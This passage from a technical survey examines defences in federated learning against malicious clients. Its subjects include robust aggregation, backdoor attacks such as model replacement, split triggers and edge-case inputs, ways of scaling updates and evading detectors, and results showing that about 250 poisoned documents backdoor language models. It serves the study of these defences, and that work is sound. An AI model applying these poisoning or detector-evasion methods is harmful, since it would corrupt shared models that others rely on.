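| 5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | no guarantee |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | no guarantee |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Preparing for 20 attackers when only five are present makes the minimum almost five times higher. Preparing for too few is worse, because the error can then be arbitrarily large. In the ten-client example with two attackers at −100, a trimmed mean with b = 1 discards only one of them and returns −11.65. Chen and colleagues prove that the finished model can be arbitrarily bad too. They recommend an estimate as close as possible to the true number of attackers, but never below it. They also show that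 Krum with NNM achieves a κ of at most 84 times the minimum. This bound confirms how the error grows with f̂, but the factor of 84 is too large to predict the accuracy of a real system.

Their advice is hard to follow in a phone network, where the number of attackers varies from round to round. Suppose one device in a hundred is malicious and the server samples 50 per round. The server has to allow for three attackers if the number is to exceed its allowance in fewer than one round in 500. Most rounds contain no attackers, so the server usually accepts a higher error for protection it does not need. The median requires no estimate of the number of attackers, but it does not avoid the higher error. With 100 honest clients and no attackers, its κ is 0.96, higher than any value in the first column of the table.

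### Who bears the cost

A robust rule does not reduce accuracy equally for all clients. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on MNIST with 20 honest clients and no attackers. They made some digits much rarer than others and divided the data unevenly among the clients. The plain mean reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.9 for Krum, 82.6 for the geometric median and 80.4 for the median. When the clients had similar data, all four reached at least 97.7.

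Those figures understate the harm to the rare digits. Karimireddy and colleagues report that the models trained with robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. They could reach 80 per cent accuracy only because the test contained few of the other digits. If every digit had counted equally, such a model would have scored 20 to 30 per cent. A client whose users mostly write one of the rare digits would have received a nearly useless model, even though its overall accuracy on the server's test looked respectable. Centred clipping avoided the problem in this experiment and matched the plain mean.

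The server can avoid part of the loss by using the robust estimate only to select clients and then averaging their updates. Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *H+* on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, with very uneven data and a fifth of the clients sending random noise. Using the median as the aggregate gave 22.8 per cent accuracy, while averaging the updates most similar to the median gave 54.2 per cent. Most of the loss therefore came from using the median as the aggregate rather than unavoidably from the noise. But the server would still exclude a client whose update differs greatly from the median, and overall accuracy does not show how well the model works for that client.

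Excluding clients can also change the mix of data the model trains on. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, point out that some labels may be underrepresented among the remaining clients, and that weighting those clients equally does not correct this. In their method, the server learns the weights together with the model. It tries an update, requests each client's loss and gradient on the updated model, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total weighted loss. This takes two exchanges with the clients per step instead of one. They report higher accuracy than existing methods, especially when the clients' data differ greatly. However, their formula lowers a client's weight when its reported loss is high, and the children's hospital will report a high loss if the shared model fits its patients badly.

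Besides choosing an aggregation rule, a consortium can recruit another hospital with similar patients. Suppose a second children's hospital replaces one of the others, so that two hospitals send −3 and eight send values averaging 1.0. The correct average is now 0.2. The trimmed mean with b = 1 discards only one of the two −3 values and returns about 0.48, compared with 0.975 when there was only one children's hospital. A second attacker would gain influence in the same way.

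## Why can a backdoor pass both kinds of defence?

The children's hospital loses influence under a robust rule because its updates differ greatly from the others. A backdoor may need only a small change to the model, so an attacker's updates can stay close to the honest ones and keep their full influence.

### What a small bias can hide

Guarantees for robust rules limit the bias, which is a distance between two lists of parameter changes, but not what the model does on a particular input. For example, if a text model has one input per word and no honest client's user has ever typed "Astoria", honest clients send a change of zero for that word's weight. Attackers who move the weight by 1 can change the output for every sentence containing the word without affecting any other sentence.

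Such a change is tiny by the measures a server uses. Suppose there are 100 clients and a million parameters, and honest updates have unit noise in almost every coordinate. Ten attackers train honestly and then each add 10 to the "Astoria" coordinate, which shifts the plain average by 1 in that coordinate. The length of their updates grows from 1,000 to 1,000.05, well within the usual variation between honest clients. Measured over all coordinates, the random error in the average is about 100 times as long as the bias the attackers add.

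The coordinate-wise median would stop this attack, because 90 of the 100 clients send zero for the word. But it would also prevent the model from learning any word that fewer than half of the clients use. In a neural network, most parameters affect the output for many inputs, so a backdoor usually spreads over coordinates where honest clients' updates are noisy.

Convergence proofs do not exclude backdoors either. They show that training reaches a model at which the honest clients' average loss has a small gradient. If no honest client has an example containing the trigger, a backdoored model can have the same loss on their data as a clean one, and so can satisfy the guarantee. Proofs for strongly convex losses also limit how far the parameters can be from the optimum, but they do not apply to neural networks, whose loss is nearly flat in many directions.

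### Replacing the model in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how a single client can plant a backdoor in a single round. Let G be the current shared model and X a version that the attacker has trained to contain the backdoor. The attacker sends

n·(X − G).

Late in training, the honest updates nearly cancel out, so the average of all n updates is about X − G and the new shared model is about X. In an image-classification test, the attacker wanted the model to classify cars with racing stripes as birds. Immediately after the attack, the backdoor worked almost every time, and accuracy on other images did not fall. Racing stripes are an ordinary feature of some cars, so nobody has to add a mark to trigger the backdoor.

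Multiplying by n makes the update long, which a detector could notice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore had the attacker include the detector's score in its own training. The attacker minimises

α·(loss on normal and backdoor examples) + (1 − α)·(anomaly score),

where α sets how much weight evasion gets. The score can be any that the attacker is able to compute, such as a distance or an angle. The attacker then multiplies the result only as far as the detector allows.

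The choice of trigger also affects how much the model has to change. In a word-prediction test, the attacker wanted the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaced "is" with rarer words and measured how large an update the backdoor needed to work well.

| Last word of the trigger | Occurrences in the Reddit posts | Length of the attacker's update |
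|---|---|---|
| is | 8,600,000 | 53.3 |
| looks | 250,000 | 45.7 |
| tastes | 11,000 | 26.7 |

A rarer trigger halved the length, probably because the model had less to unlearn. It can also make the backdoor last longer. In this model, 94 per cent of the parameters were word embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a word. A client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data, so honest clients seldom overwrite those that a rare trigger uses.

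Zhang and colleagues' Neurotoxin attack applies this idea to any neural network. Most of the length of an honest aggregate comes from a small share of the parameters. The attacker finds the parameters that honest training changes least and updates only those.

Krum can make model replacement easier. It applies one client's update in full, so the attacker doesn't need to scale up its update and only has to send a backdoored model close to the current one. Late in training, honest updates scatter around the current model, so a backdoored model close to it is near their middle and gets a good score. In a simulated round with 1,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum was very likely to choose the attacker's update even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the clients.

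### Splitting the trigger among clients

Several attackers can each plant part of a backdoor. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divided a pixel pattern into four pieces and gave one to each of four malicious clients. Each client trained on pictures that contained only its own piece and carried the label the attackers wanted. The complete pattern triggered the backdoor more reliably than any single piece, although no client had trained on it.

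Splitting the backdoor pattern among several clients helps attackers against both robust estimation and detection. Each client makes a smaller change than a client that plants the whole pattern, so its update lies closer to the geometric median of all updates. A rule that approximates the geometric median therefore gives it more weight. On a dataset of small photographs, the undivided attack failed against this rule for at least 80 rounds, while the divided attack succeeded.

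FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar. It detected some similarity among the four attackers, because they all taught the model the same false label, and gave each a lower weight than the single attacker in the undivided attack. But Xie and colleagues explain that the four weights together could still exceed the single attacker's weight. After 30 rounds on handwritten digits, the divided attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time and the undivided one 3 per cent.

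These tests favoured the attackers, because all four took part in every round of ten clients and so made up 40 per cent of it. In a phone network, the server would rarely sample four of an attacker's devices so close together.

Xie and colleagues found a pattern like that of the rare words in loan applications with 91 features. They built one trigger from features that matter a great deal to the model's normal predictions and another from features that hardly matter. Twenty rounds after the attack, the trigger made of unimportant features still worked 86 per cent of the time, while the other no longer worked at all. Training by honest participants had corrected the backdoor that relied on important features because it used those same features.

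### Inputs that almost nobody has

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, targeted edge cases, which are real but rare inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. In one test, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, it labelled handwritten sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones. The attacker mixed these examples with ordinary data and, during training, repeatedly pulled its model back to within a fixed distance of the shared model. With a carefully chosen distance, the attack got past clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, an approximate geometric median and small amounts of added noise. Attackers who could only change their data did worse, and Krum and Multi-Krum stopped them in the tests on photographs.

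Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why a small change is enough. It starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a model err. Suppose that an alteration of length at most ε′ would make the model misclassify each of m chosen inputs. The attacker can instead leave the inputs alone and change the weights of one layer so that the layer responds to each chosen input as if it had been altered, while its response to every normal input stays the same. These requirements form a system of linear equations, and the smallest solution has a size of at most

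ε′·√m/ρ,

where ρ is smallest when some inputs look almost like combinations of others to that layer. A model that is easy to fool with altered inputs therefore also has a backdoored version close by. It follows that, under the theorem's conditions, proving a model free of backdoors is at least as hard as proving it safe from adversarial examples, which nobody knows how to do in general.

However, the equations have a solution for every possible set of responses only if the layer has at least as many units as there are examples. A layer with a few hundred units cannot meet this condition for 60,000 training pictures. The theorem makes small backdoors plausible for ordinary networks but does not prove that they exist.

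Two further results concern inspecting the finished model. The first is that even if a defender has a function that labels every input correctly, determining whether the model ever disagrees with it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The second is that a backdoor can be hard to find if it affects only a tiny region of the possible inputs. For example, if a picture has 784 pixels with random brightness between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds 0.75 is less than one in 10⁴². A defender who tests random pictures will almost certainly never find a backdoor that responds only to such bright ones, and gradients don't help locate it if the model behaves perfectly everywhere else. Both results describe the worst case, and an actual backdoor may be much easier to find.

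*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives a stronger result for an attacker who controls the whole of training. Such an attacker can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, and only the holder of a secret key can exploit the backdoor. An ordinary client lacks this control, but one that succeeds at model replacement chooses the shared model's parameters for one round, until honest updates start to change them.

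Defences that stop edge-case attacks can also exclude honest clients with similar data. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes to ten honest clients, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. In another test, an honest client had 588 extra pictures of planes from a different airline. Krum rejected both this client and the attacker, and the final model was poor at recognising that airline's planes.

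### Is clipping enough?

Clipping limits the length of every update, so it directly limits model replacement. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, argue that it works well in realistic conditions. They trained a model on digits written by 3,383 people, with 30 people per round and one attacker in every round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. Most honest updates had a length below 2. When the server clipped updates to a length of 3, the attack failed and normal accuracy hardly changed. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little noise reduced the attack's success without much loss of accuracy.

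Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found clipping and noise less effective. They tested word prediction with 1,000 clients per round, 50 of them malicious. Some backdoors still worked well, and the settings that stopped them greatly reduced the model's normal accuracy. Clipping still had some effect. Five of the ten trigger sentences needed updates longer than the limit of 15 used in one of the tests.

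Much of the disagreement arises from differences in the data that honest clients hold. Sun and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labelled examples of the attacker's targets, which they considered more realistic than earlier tests. Wang and colleagues used digits from the same collection and the same number of clients, but only the attacker had their Swedish sevens. When they gave honest clients half of these rare examples, correctly labelled, the attack became weaker but still worked fairly well.

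If each update is clipped to a norm of 3 and there are 30 clients, an attacker can move the average by at most 0.1 per round. When honest clients have examples similar to the backdoor inputs, their updates counteract the attacker's changes between attacks, and the backdoor may never take hold. When no honest client has such examples, little counteracts those changes, and they add up over many rounds. Clipping therefore protects common inputs much better than rare ones. Sun and colleagues say their attack may not be the strongest possible within the limit, especially for an attacker who can plan over several rounds.

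### A certificate for each prediction

Limiting changes to a model's parameters can guarantee its behaviour if small changes cannot alter its predictions. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea. During training, the server clips the shared model's parameters and adds noise to them. To classify an input, the server makes many copies of the model, adds fresh noise to each, and returns the label that most copies predict.

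The benefit of voting follows from a standard calculation. Suppose that training without the attack would have given a model at distance δ from the poisoned one, and that the noise has standard deviation σ in each parameter. The share of noisy copies that choose any given label can then differ between the two models by at most

2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations above its mean. If σ is twice δ, this is about 20 percentage points. An input that 75 per cent of the clean copies classify as a stop sign will therefore still get at least 55 per cent of the votes after the attack, whatever the trigger looks like.

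CRFL calculates such a certificate for every input. It covers backdoors up to a certain magnitude, which depends on the number of attackers, the share of their data that they poison and the number of training rounds. Unlike a limit on bias, the certificate applies to an individual prediction. But the server's operator does not know the magnitude of a real attack and has to assume a limit, just as the trimmed mean requires an assumed number of attackers.

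The noise can also make the model much less accurate. In the calculation above, adding noise of 2δ to each of a million parameters moves the model by 2,000δ in total, which is 2,000 times as far as the change it protects against. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a backdoor attack called F3BA. CRFL stopped the attack when the noise was large enough for the certificate to cover it, but the model lost a great deal of accuracy. With less noise, the certificate no longer covered the attack.

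### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

A server that could detect and remove the attackers would not need the noise, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that detection is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers in the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues show that, without information about the structure of the data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

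Suppose one hospital's scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each scan, and the hospital specialises in a certain disease. Scans with the mark will then usually have that diagnosis. An attacker could produce exactly the same dataset by adding the mark to scans and choosing their labels, so no test on the data can distinguish the two cases.

Khaddaj and colleagues studied training sets that the defender can inspect. A federated server is in a weaker position if the attackers only poison their data, because honest software computes the updates from that data and adds no further evidence of poisoning. Attackers who alter their updates directly may leave additional traces, such as an unusual length, but they can avoid this by sending only updates that honest training could have produced.

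Detection can still work if the defender's assumptions happen to be true. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and use this assumption to derive a detection method with a guarantee. They also point out that existing defences depend on assumptions, often unstated. FoolsGold relies on attackers resembling one another more than honest clients do, and FLAME relies on honest clients forming a single majority cluster. An attacker who knows a detector's assumption can try to violate it, so tests of the detector should include attacks designed to do so.

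Several recent methods have not been tested against attackers who tailor their updates to evade the defence. In Sameera and colleagues' threat model for GShield, a 2025 detector based on update directions, attackers change labels but otherwise train as instructed. They do not adjust their updates to match the baseline, although they could by adding GShield's score to their loss, using Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method. RandEigen, a 2025 filter, has not been tested this way either. The learnable weights that Parsa and colleagues proposed the same year depend on the model's behaviour through the losses that clients report, which a backdoor on rare inputs would hardly affect. The lack of tests does not prove that the three methods would fail, but FLAME's filter did fail a test of this kind.

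### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Most guarantees for robust rules depend on the attackers' share, ε, which suggests that a small group of attackers matters less as a federation grows. But for backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned examples appears to matter more than their share, at least in centralised training.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind up to that time. The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

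| Parameters | Tokens of training text | Share of the text in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor worked in all four models with 250 poisoned documents and in none with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to correct what the model has learned about it.

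For the largest model, ε is about 0.0000016 if each token counts as one contribution. A spectral filter with a threshold of 9 would limit the bias to around √(9ε), or 0.004 standard deviations of honest noise. However, the backdoor worked even though the poisoned text made up an equally small share of the training data. A bias that shrinks towards zero with ε therefore doesn't imply that the backdoor disappears.

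The result does not transfer directly to federated learning. Souly and colleagues trained each model centrally, without separate clients, robust aggregation or clipping, and in the main experiments they scattered the poisoned documents at random through the training text. In federated learning, an attacker's documents affect the shared model in bundles, through one update per client per round. In a smaller experiment, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If so, 250 documents on one phone that takes part once would have less effect than the same documents spread over many phones and rounds.

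They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that language models usually receive afterwards. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones may require more examples.

The evidence from federated learning does not yet show whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of malicious clients or on their share of all clients. Sun and colleagues found that backdoors became less effective when fewer than 1 per cent of clients were malicious, while Wang and colleagues found that rarer attacks took longer but still succeeded with enough training. Both studies kept the total number of clients fixed in each comparison, so reducing the share of malicious clients also reduced their number. A direct test would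 add honest clients while keeping the number of malicious ones the same.

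## What if attackers are the majority, or updates are hidden from the server?

Almost all of the defences so far require that most clients are honest and that the server can see what each one sends. Attackers who can register fake clients could outnumber the honest ones. In systems that encrypt updates to protect clients' privacy, the server cannot see what each client sends.

### When honest clients are outnumbered

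When five clients send 0 and five send 100, a server that has only the updates cannot determine which five are honest. The same problem arises when attackers are the majority. If only four of ten clients are honest, the server may receive four updates at 0, four at another value and two elsewhere, and either group of four could be the honest one.

The same argument works whenever f ≥ n/2. Let n − f clients send 0, another n − f send z ≠ 0, and the remaining 2f − n send anything. Either of the first two groups could be the honest one. The honest clients' variance V is zero in both cases, so a robust rule would have to output 0 in one case and z in the other, even though it receives the same inputs. No finite κ can therefore satisfy the definition of a robust rule.

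Records of earlier rounds do not help against a malicious majority. If six of ten hospitals swapped the labels "ill" and "healthy" but otherwise trained as instructed, their updates would be as consistent over time as those of the four honest hospitals, and would vary as much. The server could not tell from the updates which group had the right labels. FoolsGold can work against a malicious majority, but only if honest updates resemble each other less than false ones do.

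The server can still narrow the answer to two candidates, 0 and z. A small amount of reliable information from outside the federation may then be enough to choose between them.

### The price of a majority

Guarantees for robust rules depend on how many clients are malicious, not on how many people control them. The threat model in *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) includes two kinds of malicious client: genuine devices that an attacker has taken over, and fake clients (sybils) that the attacker has added. Adding sybils is usually much cheaper than taking over devices. With h honest clients, an attacker needs h/4 sybils to control 20 per cent of the federation and h to control half.

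To make up half of the participants in a consortium with ten real hospitals, an attacker would need ten fake ones, each with a signed contract. In an open phone network, the attacker may need only a program that registers accounts, and may need fewer accounts than there are honest phones. If a million honest phones take part only while charging on wi-fi, and 5 per cent of them are available at any moment, then 50,000 sybils that are always available make up half of the pool from which the server samples.

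The server can make it harder for an attacker to obtain many identities, for example by requiring proof that each update comes from a genuine device. This does not protect against genuine devices that an attacker has taken over.

### A hundred clean examples

FLTrust gives the server a small dataset of its own that it knows to be clean. Cao and colleagues usually use 100 examples. They suggest that a company could ask its employees to produce them, and mention that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard for this purpose. In each round, the server trains on the clean data just as a client would, which gives it an update g₀. It then processes the clients' updates in three steps:

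1. It computes the cosine cᵢ of the angle between each client's update gᵢ and g₀, and gives the client the trust score max(cᵢ, 0).
2. It rescales every update to the length of g₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

As a formula, the aggregate is

g = Σ max(cᵢ, 0)·(‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖)·gᵢ / Σ max(cᵢ, 0).

Here is an example in two dimensions with g₀ = (1, 0), where three of the five clients are malicious:

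| Client | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest | (1.6, −1.2) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Two attackers, each | (−100, 0) | 0 | no influence |
| Third attacker | (60, 80) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

FLTrust returns (0.75, 0.22). The two honest clients alone would have given (0.8, 0), and the plain mean of all five updates is (−27.5, 15.9). The third attacker has some influence only because its update points partly in the right direction.

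Cao and colleagues tested each step by leaving it out, on MNIST with moderate differences between clients' data. Without the cut-off at zero, the error rate rose from 5 to 28 per cent even when nobody attacked. Without rescaling, attackers who enlarged their updates raised the error to 94 per cent. Cao and colleagues also tried including the server's own update in the average, with a trust score of 1. An attack designed for FLTrust then raised the error to 94 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the standard version, which leaves that update out.

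The table shows error rates in per cent under that attack, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious.

| Dataset | Plain mean, no attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 10 | 22 | 90 | 6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 18 | 34 | 24 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 58 | 69 | 82 | 20 |

FLTrust also withstood a malicious majority on three of the six datasets, where its error stayed close to the level without an attack when about 60 per cent of clients were malicious. On the other three, its error stayed close to that level when about 40 per cent were malicious.

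### How strong is this evidence?

The attack designed for FLTrust was probably far from the strongest possible. It improved each false update by trying random changes and following those that helped, for 100 steps per attacker. The MNIST model has more than 100,000 parameters, so 100 random changes explore very little of the space of possible updates. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

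Such an attack can exploit noise. Suppose the true gradient has length 100 and every update, including the server's, has unit noise in each of a million coordinates. An honest update then has a cosine of only about 0.01 with g₀, because noise makes the two nearly perpendicular. An attacker who sends the average of 80 honest updates gets about 0.066, because averaging removes most of the noise. If the attacker adds a harmful vector of the same length as that average, the cosine is still 0.047, almost five times that of an honest client. Twenty such attackers among 100 clients would have 54 per cent of the total weight. Real gradients may be less noisy than this, but an attacker can clearly earn more trust than an honest client.

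Cao and colleagues also prove that the finished model stays within a limited distance of the best one, however many clients are malicious. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. It relies on the inequality

‖g − ∇F‖ ≤ 3‖g₀ − ∇F‖ + 2‖∇F‖,

where ∇F is the true gradient. A server that ignored its clients and simply used g₀ would have an error of ‖g₀ − ∇F‖, which is less than the right-hand side. The theorem therefore does not show that the clients contribute anything. The experiments do. On MNIST, training on the 100 clean examples alone gave an error of 21 per cent, compared with 5 or 6 per cent with the clients, even under attack.

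The clean data also has to resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by increasing the share of the 100 examples drawn from a single class, which is 10 per cent in a balanced set. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Share of clean data in one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| MNIST, attack designed for FLTrust | 6 | 8 | 13 | 90 |
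| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18 | 18 | 21 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, attack designed for FLTrust | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 |

A moderate imbalance in the server's set does little harm, but the server may not notice a severe one until someone attacks. On MNIST, a set with 80 per cent of its examples in one class gave an error of only 11 per cent without an attack.

Even a representative clean set does not restore the influence of the children's hospital. Its updates point away from those of the other nine hospitals, and so probably also from the server's update, which is computed on mostly adult patients. FLTrust would then give the hospital no weight, and the model would learn about children mainly from the few examples in the clean set.

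### Testing each update

A server with clean data can also test what each update does to the model. In a rule by Fang and colleagues, which Raynal and Troncoso call error-rate-based rejection, the server builds two models for each client, one using every client's update and one leaving out that client's. If the error rate on the clean data is 12 per cent with the update and 9 per cent without it, the client's score is 3 percentage points. The server rejects the f clients with the highest scores. Another version uses the loss instead of the error rate.

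This test suffers from masking when there are many attackers. If 60 of 100 clients send the same false update, leaving one out reduces the attackers' share of the average from 60 to 59.6 per cent, so the model hardly changes. The size of the test set also limits how small an effect the server can detect. With 100 examples, the error rate changes in steps of one percentage point, so removing one client of 100 will often have no measurable effect. Cao and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues' own finding that the method fails in many cases.

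A backdoor can also pass the test, because the clean examples are unlikely to contain its trigger. FLTrust can miss a backdoor too, because a backdoored update can point largely in the right direction. FLTrust kept the success rate of one backdoor attack to 3 per cent or less, but that attack depended on enlarging the updates, which FLTrust's rescaling prevents.

### Does a good judge need to learn from others?

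Raynal and Troncoso make much the same argument about tests of a model's behaviour as about distance tests. If a participant's test data are good enough to estimate the loss of every possible model to within η, the participant can choose the model with the lowest estimated loss. That model's true loss is at most 2η above the best possible, since the estimates for it and for the best model can each be off by η. A participant who can judge every update accurately can therefore learn a model alone that is almost as good as the best possible. A participant who has much to learn from others lacks data on some kinds of input, and so cannot judge how an update affects the model's behaviour on those inputs.

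They tested this with ten participants on MNIST. Nine held between 5 and 15 per cent of the training data each, and the tenth judged their updates using varying amounts of data. An update counted as harmful if it scored badly on the whole dataset. With a random tenth of the training data, the judge accepted 37 per cent of harmful updates when it used the error rate and 32 per cent when it used a loss. When its data covered only two of the ten digits, about half of the updates it accepted were harmful. As the judge's data became more complete, its judgement improved but the benefit of collaborating shrank. The results were similar when the judge was a server with its own test set.

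All the participants in this experiment were honest, so the harmful updates came from ordinary training. Accepting many of them would probably have done little damage. A deliberate attack could be easier to notice if it did more harm, or harder if the attacker designed it to pass the test.

The theorem is also less restrictive than it sounds, because the server only has to evaluate the n updates it receives, not every possible model. This takes far less data than training does. By a standard inequality, 1,000 test examples that the clients have never seen are enough to estimate the error rates of 100 models to within 6.4 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, however many parameters the models have. In FLTrust's MNIST experiments, 100 examples were too few to train a good model but enough to guide the server's use of clients' updates.

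However, a margin of 6.4 points is too wide to catch an attacker who degrades the model by a tenth of a point per round. A larger test set also does not help with inputs missing from it. Raynal and Troncoso's argument therefore does not apply to a small clean dataset when inputs are common, but it still applies when they are rare, and rare inputs are often the reason for collaborating.

### When the server sees only the sum

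All of these methods require the server to examine individual updates, which can reveal private data. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

In a common version, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for each coordinate, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. A and B agree on 40, A and C on −7, and B and C on 12.

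| Client | What it sends |
|---|---|
| A | 1.0 + 40 − 7 = 34.0 |
| B | 0.9 − 40 + 12 = −27.1 |
| C | 1.1 + 7 − 12 = −3.9 |
| Sum | 3.0 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the server gets the correct sum. Real systems draw the numbers from a large finite range that wraps around at the end, so a single message reveals nothing about the client's value.

Secure aggregation hides every client's update from the server, including an attacker's. If nine clients send 1 and the tenth sends −59, the server sees only the total of −50. That total may look suspicious, but the server cannot tell which client is responsible, and ten clients sending −5 each would have produced the same total. The server cannot compute a median, Krum's distances or FLTrust's cosines from a sum. It also has no record of any client's past behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey that has not been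 peer-reviewed, lists such privacy mechanisms among the reasons it is hard to establish who did what after an attack.

The server can still test the combined model and discard a bad round, but one persistent attacker could then spoil every round it takes part in. As a compromise, a system called SHARE reveals the sums of small random groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages. As with bucketing, a few attackers can corrupt many groups. With 100 clients in groups of ten, five attackers can be enough to defeat any robust rule.

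### Proving that an update is short

A client can prove that its hidden update satisfies a condition without revealing the update. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) use these zero-knowledge proofs in *RoFL* to limit the update's length. They chose this condition because it can be checked efficiently, whereas most robust rules and detectors would need general-purpose secure computation, which they consider too inefficient.

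Each client first sends a commitment to every entry of its update. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: it hides the value, but the client cannot change the value later. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) gives the form used in RoFL as

C = g^Δ · h^r,

where Δ is the entry, r is a secret random number, and g and h are public elements of a mathematical group. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, which gives a commitment to the sum of the two entries. The server can therefore check that the commitments match the total from secure aggregation. The client also proves that the committed entries stay within the limit, and the server rejects any update without a valid proof.

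The proof system, called Bulletproofs, produces short proofs whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, but the time to create and check them grows in proportion to the number of entries. The commitments take up more space than the proofs. At a typical 32 bytes each, a million commitments total 32 megabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for an unencrypted update.

RoFL can limit either the size of each entry in an update or the update's total length. A limit on each entry alone would still let small shifts add up over a million entries.

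Lycklama and colleagues tested how well a limit on update length stops attacks, without the encryption. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, an attacker controlling one client in a single round could plant a backdoor by enlarging its update. A limit of 4 on the digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 prevented this, even when the attacker adapted to it. An attacker present in every round could maintain a backdoor for common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, unless the server applied a limit of 1 on the digits or 5 on CIFAR-10. These limits hardly reduced normal accuracy. They were much less effective against backdoors for rare inputs, which matches earlier findings on clipping.

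A proof that an update's length is within the limit does not restrict its direction. Attackers who stay within the limit can still shift the average by working together, even when the honest clients all send identical updates, whereas a median would have no error in that case.

### Measuring distances between hidden updates

Krum needs only the distances between updates, and the clients can compute those without revealing the updates to anyone. They do this using secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that are useless on their own.

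To share the number 5, a client picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line 5 + 3x. It gives other clients the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. One share does not reveal the secret, because any secret is possible with a suitable slope, but two shares determine the line and so its value at x = 0. Suppose that a second client shares the number 1 using the line 1 + 2x, which gives 3, 5 and 7. Each holder subtracts one share from the other and squares the result, which gives 25, 36 and 49. These lie on the parabola (4 + x)², and its value at zero is

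3·25 − 3·36 + 49 = 16.

This is the squared distance between 5 and 1, although no holder knew either number. A real protocol also adds shared random numbers so that the three results reveal only the distance.

Two earlier protocols, BREA and ByzSecAgg, run Multi-Krum in this way. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) adds nearest-neighbour mixing, which helps when clients have different data. The server uses the distances to find each client's nearest neighbours, then retrieves a disguised sum of their updates without showing the clients which updates it combined. It sends shares of the disguised sums back to the clients, who remove the disguise and compute new distances for Krum or Multi-Krum.

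The protocol tolerates b Byzantine clients, and up to z clients who pool their shares to spy on others, if

n > max{3b, 2(z + b)}.

With 100 clients, b can be at most 33, but then z can be at most 16. The server must not collude with any client. Mixing has the same robustness guarantee with encryption as without it.

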